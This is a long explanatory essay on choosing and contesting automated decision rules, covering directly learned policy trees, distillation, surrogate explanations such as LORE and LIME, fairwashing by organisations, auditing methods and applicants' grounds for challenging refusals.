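Suppose the outcome model gives a household an 80% chance of keeping its home with a grant and a 60% chance without one, and caseworkers approved grants for half of such households. This household received a grant and kept its home, so its score for "grant" is 0.8 + (1 − 0.8)/0.5 = 1.2, and its score for "refuse" is 0.6. If it had lost its home, its score for "grant" would have been 0.8 + (0 − 0.8)/0.5 = −0.8.

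A single score can be impossible as a probability, such as 120%, but the average scores are right, given enough data, if either of the two models is right. Statisticians call this property double robustness. For example, if only 70% of such households keep their homes with a grant, the corrections lower the average score for "grant" from 0.8 to 0.7. The office would also have to subtract something for the cost of each grant, or the winning tree would probably approve nearly everyone.

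The method depends on two conditions. First, the recorded facts must account for any link between the caseworkers' choices and how households would have fared. If caseworkers met families and favoured those who seemed organised, the estimates will overstate how much the grants help. Second, every sort of household must have had some chance of each decision. This year's 10,000 applications would not meet the second condition if the network always treats identical files identically, because nobody could see how the same sort of household fares under the other decision. In that case, the office would need records from the years when caseworkers decided.

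Zhou and colleagues prove that the learned tree's shortfall against the best possible tree shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of past cases, so quadrupling the cases halves the shortfall. The guarantee doesn't cover the gap between the best tree and the best policy of any kind.

The two models in step 1 can be as complicated as the office likes, since it discards them once it has the tree. The method resembles distillation because the tree learns partly from a complicated model's predictions. But the method corrects those predictions with real outcomes, and it selects the tree for estimated benefit rather than agreement with a teacher model.

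### Housing in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 homeless people in 2024 and about 28,600 units of permanent housing, many of them occupied, according to Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*. A questionnaire gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Many American communities have used guidance that gives people who score 8 or more priority for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive form of help. People who score 4 to 7 are recommended for a short-term rent subsidy, and those who score below 4 can receive only basic services.

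Anyone can check a rule like that, but it may not be a good one. Its designers didn't base the cut-offs on evidence about who benefits from which kind of housing, or on how often units become free, so people can qualify for housing when none is available. The organisation behind the questionnaire called for new approaches in 2020.

*Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2022) replaces the score with a tree of yes-or-no questions that sorts people into queues by how much they would probably benefit from each kind of help. A fixed table lists which kinds of housing each queue can receive, so people know from the first day what they qualify for. Within those limits, housing goes to whoever has waited longest. Using records of homeless young people, the researchers estimate that the rate of leaving homelessness would be 7% higher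 for Black people and 15% higher for those under 17, with waits as short as under a plain first-come, first-served system.

Tang and colleagues instead put a price on each kind of housing to reflect how scarce it is. Each person joins the queue with the highest value of

estimated outcome with this housing − price of this housing

In an invented example, one person has an 80% chance of a good outcome in supportive housing, 65% with a rent subsidy and 50% with services alone. Subtracting prices of 0.25, 0.05 and 0 leaves 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, so this person joins the queue for the subsidy. Supportive housing would help them more, but someone else would probably gain more from the unit. On past records, the policy improved the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year. Requiring equal treatment or equal results across racial groups reduced the benefit very little.

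The pricing formula is short, but the outcome estimates it uses may come from a complex statistical model. In that case, a person who disputed the 65% would again have to challenge a black box. The queues of Rahmattalabi and colleagues are easier to contest because a person's answers to the questions in the decision tree determine which queue they join.

Los Angeles doesn't appear to have adopted either policy. The researchers' three-year project with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) led to a report, *CESTTRR* by Rice, Milburn and colleagues (2023). USC, the university behind the work, describes the result as recommendations for improving the intake assessment. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a study with policymakers in the city, found no consensus on how to design an AI matching system.

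LAHSA, the researchers' partner, has since lost much of its role. MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026) reports that the county will take over LAHSA's management of homelessness data. In November 2026, a federal judge approved transferring LAHSA's federal homelessness money to the county (Gerda, *Judge makes it official*, 2026). Anyone who wants to introduce a learned rule now has to persuade a different agency.

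The city's mayor, meanwhile, wants to change one feature of the present system. According to Newsroom America's *LA to Take Control of Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units* (2026), the system offers 91% of the city's units for homeless people to households from anywhere in the county, with no preference for people living on the city's own streets. Better estimates of who benefits wouldn't resolve this dispute, because it is about what the rule should be.

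### What a teacher can add

People who favour distillation reply that a direct search can find only rules of a form somebody thought to include, whereas Koster and colleagues got the idea for their shared-pool rule by watching a network.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) searches directly, without a neural teacher, for short programs that assign factory jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The method repeatedly alters a program's structure, tunes its numbers and keeps the best version. On eight public benchmarks, the programs beat both the usual rules of thumb and neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, even when the programs were developed with only 100 practice runs.

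But people had supplied the parts of each program. It chooses among five scheduling rules that factories already use, such as "shortest job first", by comparing weighted sums of five quantities that the researchers defined. It can't produce a sixth rule. This restriction evidently does little harm where experts already know the sensible moves, as in factory scheduling, but it would do more in a new kind of problem like the shared pool.

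A teacher network can also label any number of invented cases. If the office grew a tree with 1,000 leaves from its 10,000 applications, each leaf would be based on about ten households, and a few atypical ones could change its decision. The network could label thousands of invented households for each leaf. This would make the tree more stable, but it would add no new facts about the world, because each label is only the network's prediction.

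In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a recent study, a distilled decision tree matched its teacher network at controlling a simulated swimmer, with an average reward of 355 for both. On a two-legged walking task, the tree's reward was 1,815 and the network's was 3,917. The study didn't train trees directly on either task, so a directly trained tree might have done better or worse.

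The choice of tree-growing program also complicates such comparisons. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) fits its trees to neural experts with CART, a method from 1984 that picks one question at a time. Rudin objects to judging decision trees by CART, since modern programs can find small trees that are much more accurate than CART's. A fair comparison would run the same modern tree search separately on the original data and on the teacher's labels, with the size of the tree held fixed.

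Until someone compares the two methods directly, the choice between them has to depend on the type of problem. Learning the rule directly looks stronger for tabular records with partly random outcomes, provided that past decisions varied enough for comparison. Bail fits that description, and hardship grants probably do too. Distillation has more to offer when each decision changes the situations that follow, a simulator can supply as much practice as needed, and nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like.

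## The view that the network should stay and be described by a rule

The office could also keep using the network to make decisions and give applicants a surrogate rule that describes them. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019) defend this approach in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*. They want data scientists to be free to use any model, even one that nobody can read, as long as it comes with an explanation.

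### The case for a description

The main advantage is that the decisions stay as good as the network can make them, whereas replacing the network with the tree would change 600 of them.

This matters most where no short rule could replace the network. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that an organisation can't swap a large language model for a decision tree. Leonelli criticises surrogate explanations and would rather use a readable probability model for the reasoning and the language model only to extract facts from documents. But an office that relies on a language model to judge applicants' letters and can't build such a system may only be able to offer a rule that describes the model's decisions.

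One description can also serve many readers. Pedreschi and colleagues mention applicants, developers, regulators, competition authorities and civil rights groups. A developer might learn from it that the network relies on an accidental pattern in the data, just as an image model may recognise an object by its usual background. A regulator could check it for forbidden criteria. The owner wouldn't have to publish the network, which helps if the office bought it from a company that wants to keep it secret.

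Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Unmasking the Shadows*, tested whether extracted rules expose discrimination. They trained a random forest on 480 loan applications and ran three rule-extraction programs on it. All three summed up the forest in two lines: refuse applicants with a bad credit history and approve everyone else. The researchers then changed 30 women's approvals in the data to refusals and trained a new forest, which approved only 5 of 86 women. The rules that all three programs extracted from the new forest included gender.

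The method missed a milder bias. When the researchers changed only 15 approvals, the resulting forest approved 67% of women and 85% of men. The rules agreed with the forest in 99% of cases, but none of them mentioned gender. If this forest had refused a woman because of her gender, she would have read in the rules that only credit history counted, even though nobody had tampered with them.

### From one tree for everyone to one rule per person

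In 1996, Craven and Shavlik used a program called Trepan to grow a decision tree from a network's answers. They also introduced fidelity, which is still the main measure for judging such trees.

Pedreschi and colleagues argue that one set of rules for everybody is often either too crude to be accurate or too complicated to read. They expect better results from describing the network only in the neighbourhood of one person, where its behaviour is probably simpler. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, built a program called LORE that does this. For Marta, it would work as follows:

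1. Make 500 copies of her file. Over ten rounds, alter the copies by swapping entries between them and replacing some entries with other plausible values. After each round, keep the files with the highest scores.
2. Do the same with another 500 copies, but favour files that the network approves.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the 1,000 files and the network's decisions on them.
4. Read off Marta's path through the tree, which becomes her rule. Then find the paths that end in an approval and keep those that would require the fewest changes to her file.

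The score in step 1 for an invented file *z* is

[same decision as Marta] + (1 − distance from Marta's file) − [identical to Marta's file]

where each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The search therefore produces files that are close to hers without simply copying it. Step 2 uses the same formula with "opposite decision" in the first bracket. Having equal numbers of both kinds helps the tree find the border between refusal and approval.

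Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 who is refused a loan. The rule is "if aged 25 or under, a clerk, and income at most 900, then refuse." Four paths in LORE's decision tree lead to approval. Two of them require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different job, so LORE reports those two.

They tested LORE on census, criminal justice and credit data. Its trees agreed with the black box about the person in question in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% for a single tree covering everyone. LORE's trees were also smaller, averaging four or five levels instead of six to twelve. The opposite rules were much less reliable. When the researchers changed a person's data to match an opposite rule, the black box reversed its decision only about 59% of the time. If Marta spent 600 euros of her savings because of such a rule, she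 might well be refused again.

Trepan and LORE are now part of the field's history. According to Leonelli, who names LIME and SHAP as the methods, the dominant approach in 2026 is still to explain a model after the fact. LIME runs the model on random variations of a person's file and fits a weighted sum to the results, while SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the decision. Both produce a list of weights, such as "savings: 0.3 towards refusal", rather than a rule. Guidotti and colleagues object that such weights are harder to follow than a rule. The weights also don't show Marta the level at which her savings would stop counting against her.

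### Rules that outsiders fit

In these examples, the office, or someone it cooperates with, produces the explanation. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for auditors who can't query the system. They need only a set of past cases with the system's scores and the eventual outcomes.

The auditors train one readable model to imitate the system's scores and another of the same type to predict the outcomes. Each model adds up a separate contribution from every feature, so the auditors can compare the two feature by feature. If being in a certain age group raises the imitated score more than it raises the actual risk, the system may be treating that group too harshly.

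Tan and colleagues first checked the method on systems whose workings they partly knew. One was a police score for how likely someone was to be carrying a weapon, which gave 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The imitation recovered these numbers exactly. Another was a Chicago police score. The police said it used only 8 of the 16 facts in the data, and the imitation gave no importance to the other 8.

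They then applied the method to COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts. The imitation assigned African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes supported. But it imitated COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. More complicated models did no better, and 3,000 extra cases barely helped.

The auditors probably lacked some of the facts that COMPAS used. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing fact affects both the score and the outcome, the two readable models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The errors were weakly correlated for COMPAS (between 0.10 and 0.13), and the correlation was close to zero for the other systems.

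This method's main strength is that the organisation being audited doesn't choose the model that describes its system. The auditors can also include race and gender in that model, even if the original system leaves them out, and so detect bias that enters through related facts such as income.

### Who chooses the rule

The main objection to surrogate rules is that the organisation publishing one usually has an interest in what it shows. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a company that builds software for detecting skin cancer, and wants the doctors who use it to understand it, with a bank that has refused a loan. The bank expects the customer to use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to choose one that gives no grounds for a challenge.

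The bank can do this without lying outright, because many different rules describe the same system about equally well, just as many models fit the same data in the previous section. Some of these rules may look much fairer than others. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call it fairwashing when an organisation uses such a rule to make an unfair system look fair. They wrote a program called LaundryML to show how easy this is.

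They imagine that a group of people sues a company and demands an explanation. The company proceeds like this:

1. It runs its black box on the group's files and records the decisions.
2. It searches for a short list of rules with the lowest value of

   (1 − β) × disagreement with the black box + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between two groups, such as men and women. The higher the company sets β, the more the search favours lists that look fair.
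3. It forbids one of the conditions in the winning list and searches again, repeating this until it has 50 different lists.
4. It tries other values of β and λ, which produced up to 600 lists in the researchers' experiments.
5. It discards every list that is more than half as unfair as the black box, and publishes the remaining list with the highest fidelity.

The search program is a modified version of CORELS, which Rudin recommends for finding readable rules that can replace black boxes. The researchers tried the procedure on two random forests. One used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other used the Florida records of people assessed with COMPAS to predict reoffending.

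| Data | Groups compared | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the published rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The census result is more worrying because the rule agrees with the black box for nine people in ten. The reoffending rule contradicts the decisions about a quarter of the group, so many of those people could see that something was wrong. When the researchers ranked the importance of each fact with a standard tool, gender came second in the census black box but last in the rule.

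Explanations for one person are even easier to launder, because they only have to fit that person's decision. For each of 2,634 women in the census data who had received the unfavourable result from the black box, LaundryML found a rule that agreed with the black box about her and showed no unfairness among similar people. Each woman could have checked the rule against her own file and found that it fitted. This is a problem for methods like LORE, which are promoted mainly for describing one person's neighbourhood.

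These demonstrations by researchers on public data don't show how often organisations do this, but they establish that high fidelity is no evidence of honesty.

### New people and new models

A rule chosen to make an unfair model look fair might fail when other people check it. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the suing group, which gave some hope of detecting such rules. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this further on four datasets and four types of black box in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*.

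They again looked for descriptions at most half as unfair as the black box. These had a fidelity above 92% on census incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card result means little, because those black boxes already had gaps of only 1 to 4 percentage points. The descriptions did about as well on people whose data the company hadn't used to make them. An auditor who assembled a second group of complainants would therefore miss most of the manipulation.

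The descriptions also fit other models. One with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model trained on the same data. A company could therefore update its system and keep using the old, flattering description.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest instead computing the lowest and highest unfairness that any description of a certain type could show at a given fidelity, such as 95%. If the range is narrow, the company has little room to cheat. The range was wider for census incomes than for reoffending, which fits the finding that census incomes were easier to launder. An office that published this range with its rule would at least reveal how much choice it had.

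### Where the errors fall

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved that even an honest description of an unfair system tends to understate the unfairness. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *T* be the share of the network's approvals that the rule also approves, and *F* the share of the network's refusals that the rule approves by mistake. If both are the same for men and women, then

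gap shown by the rule = (*T* − *F*) × gap in the network's decisions

Unless the rule is perfect, *T* − *F* is less than 1, so the gap shrinks. A dishonest rule shrinks it much further by making different errors for each group. In the following invented example, the network approves 40% of women and 60% of men, there are equal numbers of both, and the two rules have the same fidelity:

| | Women approved | Men approved | Gap | Fidelity |
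|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 40% | 60% | 20 points | |
| Honest rule | 41.8% | 58.2% | 16.4 points | 0.91 |
| Laundered rule | 52% | 54% | 2 points | 0.91 |

The honest rule gets 9% of cases wrong in either direction, for both men and women. The laundered rule wrongly shows a fifth of the refused women as approved and a tenth of the approved men as refused. Comparing the errors for men and women reveals a difference between the two rules that overall fidelity does not show.

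Shamsabadi and colleagues turned this into a test called FRAUD-Detect. It tabulates how often the rule and the system agree and disagree for each group, then measures how far the two groups' tables diverge. The auditor needs only the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the published rule. The divergence was considerably larger for laundered rules than for honest ones, in some cases by more than 0.6.

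They also considered a company that knows about the test and deliberately keeps the divergence low. Such a company could only produce rules with a remaining gap of more than 10 percentage points. This limits how much it can hide, but a company with a gap of 17 points could still hide several points.

The test also works only if the auditor knows who belongs to which group and suspects the right one. If the office's network disadvantages people who rent from private landlords, a comparison of men and women won't reveal it. A rule written in good faith may also fit a small group badly, so a large divergence is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud.

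### Letting auditors question the system

Defenders of surrogate rules can answer that the office shouldn't have the final say. An auditor could run thousands of invented applications through the network and fit a new rule to its decisions. Guidotti and colleagues assume this kind of access and expect that courts could obtain it.

Bordt and colleagues object that access on this scale makes the explanation unnecessary. Auditors who want to know whether the network treats women worse can change the gender on the test applications and compare the decisions. That works when they know what to look for, but Tan and colleagues point out that a readable model can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, such as the strangely low risk that their imitation of COMPAS assigned to 18- and 19-year-olds. A surrogate rule may be more useful to an auditor for suggesting problems to investigate than as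 evidence of them.

Auditors also need to be sure that they are questioning the system that makes the real decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a platform that falsifies some of its answers to an auditor. Above a manipulation rate of 32%, an auditor with no other source of information wrongly concludes that the platform is fair. An auditor with a second source, even an imperfect one, can count the contradictions between that source and the platform's answers, which increase as the platform falsifies more. In Marta's city, a tenants' association could provide such a source by collecting its members' decision letters.

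Handing over a sample of past decisions is no safer. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines whether statistical tests can detect when an organisation has altered the sample, and notes that a dishonest organisation could keep drawing samples until one looked fair and passed the tests.

### Fixing the method in advance

LaundryML depends on the freedom to try many settings and pick a convenient result. Aïvodji and colleagues blamed this freedom partly on European data protection law, which didn't define a valid explanation (the EU's highest court has since addressed that question in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet). A regulator could remove much of that freedom by prescribing the program, its settings and the data, so that the office would have only one rule to publish.

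The regulator would have to prescribe even the random numbers that LORE uses. LORE makes random changes to the files, so it can give the same person different rules on different runs. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times for each person and measured how much the facts mentioned in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning that they were always the same. The average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the data and the black box.

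The office would still choose the network, so it could train twenty equally accurate ones, run the prescribed program on each, and deploy the one with the most presentable rule. An owner can also tamper with a network directly. Aïvodji and colleagues cite research in which variants of LIME and SHAP understated the unfairness of manipulated black boxes.

A prescribed method can also miss a bias without any manipulation. In Sabbatini and Calegari's loan experiment, all three programs left out the milder gender bias, so a regulator who had prescribed any of them would not have learned of it.

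### Proving which network decided

Cryptography can prevent the office from showing auditors one network and using another. In January, the office would run the network's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string, which is called a commitment. Changing even one weight would produce a different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the published one.

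The office would attach a zero-knowledge proof to its June refusal of Marta. This is data that lets anyone verify that the January network gives "refuse" for her file, without learning the network's weights. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed using such proofs for automated decisions.

Related research tries to certify that a secret model is fair. Examples include *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), *FairProof* for neural networks, and *Confidential-PROFITT* for the training of decision trees. Such a certificate could reassure a regulator who isn't allowed to see the model, but only about the measure of fairness it covers.

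The proof would show Marta that the office hadn't made up a special decision for her, but not whether the network was any good. If her savings figure was wrong, she would still get a valid proof that the network refuses people with that figure. The office could also publish a rule that made the network look better than it is, because the commitment to the network doesn't cover the description.

The office could also commit to its rule and its 10,000 applications. In principle, it could then prove how often the rule and the network agree for men and for women, and outsiders could compare the errors for the two groups, as Shamsabadi and colleagues do, without seeing anyone's file.

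Another remedy, which needs no cryptography, is for the office to promise to pay the grant whenever its published rule approves an applicant, even if the network refuses. In the invented example, 12% of all women are approved by the laundered rule but refused by the network, and the office would have to pay all of them. That would give it a strong reason to publish an accurate rule. But the rule would then decide some of the cases, so the office would be partly replacing the network.

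## The view that contesting takes other evidence than a rule

Marta could know exactly how the office's network treated her file and still be unable to show that it should have paid her. Freiesleben and colleagues think that most people who receive an explanation are in this position. They name three kinds of evidence that should make a decision maker reverse a refusal, none of which is a rule: disagreement among equally good models, a wrong entry in the file, and a relevant fact that nobody considered.

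### Wrong by the office's own standard

Suppose the office wants to pay every household that would otherwise lose its home. Let *y* be 1 for such a household and 0 for any other. Nobody knows *y* when an application arrives, so the office estimates its probability and pays if the estimate is above a threshold τ, say 50%. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the decision against two standards:

- The normatively correct decision follows the truth: pay if *y* = 1.
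- The epistemically correct decision follows the true odds: pay if *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p*(*x*) is the probability that *y* = 1 for a household with the facts *x*.

The office can fail the second standard because its network estimates *p* badly or because the file doesn't contain the true *x*. It can also meet the second standard and fail the first. If 30% of households with Marta's facts would lose their homes, refusing all of them is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect for the 30% who would.

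Both normative standards hold the office only to aims and risks it has already accepted, whether or not those aims are good. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because most disputes of this kind end in negotiation rather than in court. An office that takes its own principles seriously should give way once someone shows that it has broken them.

They then rank what a person might be able to establish, from strongest to weakest:

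| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the truth about this household | A relevant fact that the office didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this household's facts warrant | A wrong entry, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The network would decide some similar file wrongly | A counterfactual or an Anchor that clashes with common sense |
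| Somewhere inaccuracy | The network's estimate is off for some similar file | A LIME weight that clashes with common sense |

Only the top two levels concern the decision about the applicant. Most models make a mistake somewhere, so the bottom two give the office little reason to pay.

### An error next door

Explanations are supposed to help by exposing clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found a striking one in a set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 and would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower. (They picked the closest such case among all the refused applicants, and the model was a poor one, a tree with 16 levels that was right in 68% of test cases. Approving everybody would have been right in about 70%.)

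A counterfactual explanation does not show that the refusal was a mistake, even if we assume that two very similar files deserve the same decision. The counterfactual is a file very similar to the applicant's that gets the opposite decision, so under that assumption one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the explanation does not show which. The applicant has a case only if the wrong decision is the refusal, not the approval of the hypothetical file.

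An artificial example in the same study shows the second possibility. Each applicant has a single number *x* between 0 and 1, which is their true probability of repayment, and the lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model estimates 2*x* for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, but would approve the same applicant at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. This counterfactual reveals a fault in the model, because someone at 0.26 should also be refused, but the applicant at 0.2 has no claim to the loan.

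LIME and Anchors have the same problem. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME would show a higher *x* counting against approval when it should count towards it, yet the model decides correctly for everyone within 0.1 of that applicant. An Anchor is a condition under which the model's decision almost never changes, here *x* between 0.25 and 0.75, where the model approves. That condition wrongly includes people below 0.5, but an applicant at 0.55 still gets the right decision.

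These results hold even if the person's common sense is sound, which it often isn't. For example, a lender may have good legal reasons to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high incomes sometimes go with unstable self-employment.

### What a counterfactual can support

The proof assumes that the applicant has an explanation and common sense but no documents. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for a more practical purpose. Its example is a letter telling an applicant that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. The statement holds everything else in the file constant and describes only how the decision depends on the facts, so the bank can produce it without revealing or even understanding the model's inner workings.

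Its main use in contesting a decision is to point to an entry worth checking, as the letter about Marta's savings did. This matters because an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person and need not say which of them affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues also note that if an official decides the case afresh and ignores the algorithm, an explanation of the first decision has no practical effect on the second.

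Huang and Grote find that counterfactuals work best against discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. Behm had a case only if a better test score would have brought an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score but didn't affect his work, for which he had reports from earlier jobs. For racial discrimination, one counterfactual may be enough: "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." It doesn't matter if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

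This is consistent with the proof above, because the complaint is different. A counterfactual about race shows that the decision depended on something the employer may not use, which is a fault whether or not the applicant would have done the job well.

The right counterfactual is hard to get. Being white or being a man might not have helped an applicant on its own, while being a white man would have. With two forbidden characteristics there are three combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. The organisation could also choose to disclose only counterfactuals that reveal no fault. If the fault is a typing error, whether the counterfactual mentions the mistyped entry is a matter of luck.

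Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to put their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows which questions are usually useful. They would limit the number of questions because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. They admit that providing counterfactuals this way takes far more resources than supporters of counterfactuals had hoped.

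### When equally good models disagree

Rudin takes a large set of equally good models as a sign that a readable one exists. The same set may give Marta a reason to challenge her refusal, because models that are equally accurate overall can decide some people's cases differently. This is called predictive multiplicity, and in neural networks it can result from something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

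Suppose the office trains 100 networks by the same procedure and 40 of them would pay her. If paying is epistemically correct, 60 networks are wrong, and if refusing is correct, 40 are wrong. Either way, a network picked at random had at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version, on the assumption that the file is accurate:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

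The office can answer by giving a good reason to prefer the network it uses. Training only a couple of others wouldn't be enough, because two networks would often agree by chance. In a case like Marta's, the office would report an average disagreement of only 24% if it used two networks instead of 100. Freiesleben and colleagues want it to draw the networks at random, without regard to the applicant's facts, rather than choose ones that happen to agree about her.

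They count this disagreement among the grounds for reversal, which seems too strong. The smaller of two shares that add up to 100% is never more than half, so the formula can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It can show that the office had little basis for its confidence, which is a good reason to look at the case again. To justify a payment, though, the office needs a further principle, such as giving applicants the benefit of the doubt. Agreement also proves little, since 100 networks trained on the same biased records may all be wrong.

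Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, apply such a principle to prisoners by giving each one the lowest risk score from any of the similarly accurate models. They report that this deals effectively with arbitrary differences. The office's equivalent would be to pay everyone whom at least one network approves. That would cost more with every network it trained, and on a fixed budget someone else would go without.

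Singh and Castillo also found that their models agreed about individuals much more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. If the office's networks behave similarly, this ground will help only a minority of applicants, and an office can't know how many until it measures the disagreement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measures of disagreement about a single person and suggests giving the results to organisations that use the system, so that they can judge which outputs to rely on. Freiesleben and colleagues would also tell the applicant.

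Disagreement between models may matter less where officials make the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, points out that researchers have generally not tested this. The experiment randomly varied which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw. No official was involved in Marta's case, so the choice of network alone could have settled the outcome.

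### A wrong entry, a missing fact

The second ground is simpler. If Marta's savings figure is wrong, she needs her bank statement and a way to find out whether the true figure changes the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues would show her the data on file and let her run the network on a limited number of altered versions. If the network approves the corrected file, the office can't dismiss that result without casting doubt on the network it uses for everyone else.

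In this argument, Marta claims that the network is right and the file is wrong, whereas in the argument from disagreement she accepts the file and questions the network. She can still use both, as lawyers do when they plead in the alternative.

A person contesting on the third ground accepts both the file and the network's estimate. Suppose Marta does have 2,600 euros, but in a fixed-term account that she can't touch until next spring. The network has an input for the amount of savings but none for whether the owner can withdraw them. Freiesleben and colleagues compare raising such a fact to a student answering an accusation of cheating with early drafts and handwritten notes. They call such facts overruling evidence and appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also prove that, if the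 decision maker estimates the odds perfectly with and without the extra facts, using those facts never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

No office estimates perfectly, and this one has no model for estimating how much a locked account changes the odds. Marta would have to explain why it matters, and a person would have to weigh her explanation. European law gives some applicants a right to human intervention. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that this can be expensive, as can training extra networks. They reply that a decision maker who can't afford to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

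### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, also doubts that technical explanations help, but for a different reason. Philosophers of science separate how someone arrived at an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). The parties to a court case want the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them to the outcome, not an account of which neurons fired while the judge was deciding. Górski thinks that a borrower refused by a credit-scoring model is owed the same. The model's weights and formulas belong to the context of discovery. Even the complete source code wouldn't tell borrowers how to protect their interests, so a bank that hands over such material complies with the law only formally.

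*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of age to distinguish an explanation from a justification. "We took your age into account" may be a true explanation of a refused loan, but it doesn't justify the refusal and may even suggest discrimination. A justification would refer to a policy, for instance that borrowers must finish repaying before they retire. The applicant can then dispute the policy or whether it covers their case.

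However, a justification that the office writes afterwards may have nothing to do with the decision. The network could refuse Marta because of some quirk in its training, and the office could then write a page about the careful use of public money. Górski expects that language models could draft such justifications, and warns that they can present false information as fact. A judge's written reasons constrain the judge, whatever the judge was actually thinking, because a higher court can overturn a judgment whose reasons fail. The office's reasons would constrain it in the same way only if it had to pay Marta whenever those reasons failed.

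A replacement rule avoids this problem because the savings limit in the letter also produced the refusal. The office would still have to justify the limit.

### The people a short rule gets wrong

Marta's locked account would also be a problem for the tree, which refuses anyone with more than 2,000 euros. Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases it shouldn't, given its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should cover. The savings limit presumably exists to turn away people who can help themselves. It turns away Marta, who can't, and lets through a household with 1,900 euros in the bank and a boat it could sell.

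One alternative to a rule is a standard, such as "pay households in serious need." *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

Kaplow treats simplicity as a separate question, so a network can resemble a rule even though it is complex. Its weights are fixed before anyone applies, as a rule's terms are, and because it is so detailed it may produce fewer wrong decisions than a four-line rule. But the advantage of rules for the people subject to them depends on those people being able to work out easily how a rule applies to them, which they can't do with a network.

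In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) defends rules even though they fit some cases badly. DeCew explains in a review of the book that Schauer regards rules as entrenched generalisations, which control decisions even in those cases. For example, a ban on alcohol for people under 21 doesn't stop older people from drinking irresponsibly. Schauer thinks this doesn't make the rule defective, though it does raise the question of whether to keep or revise it.

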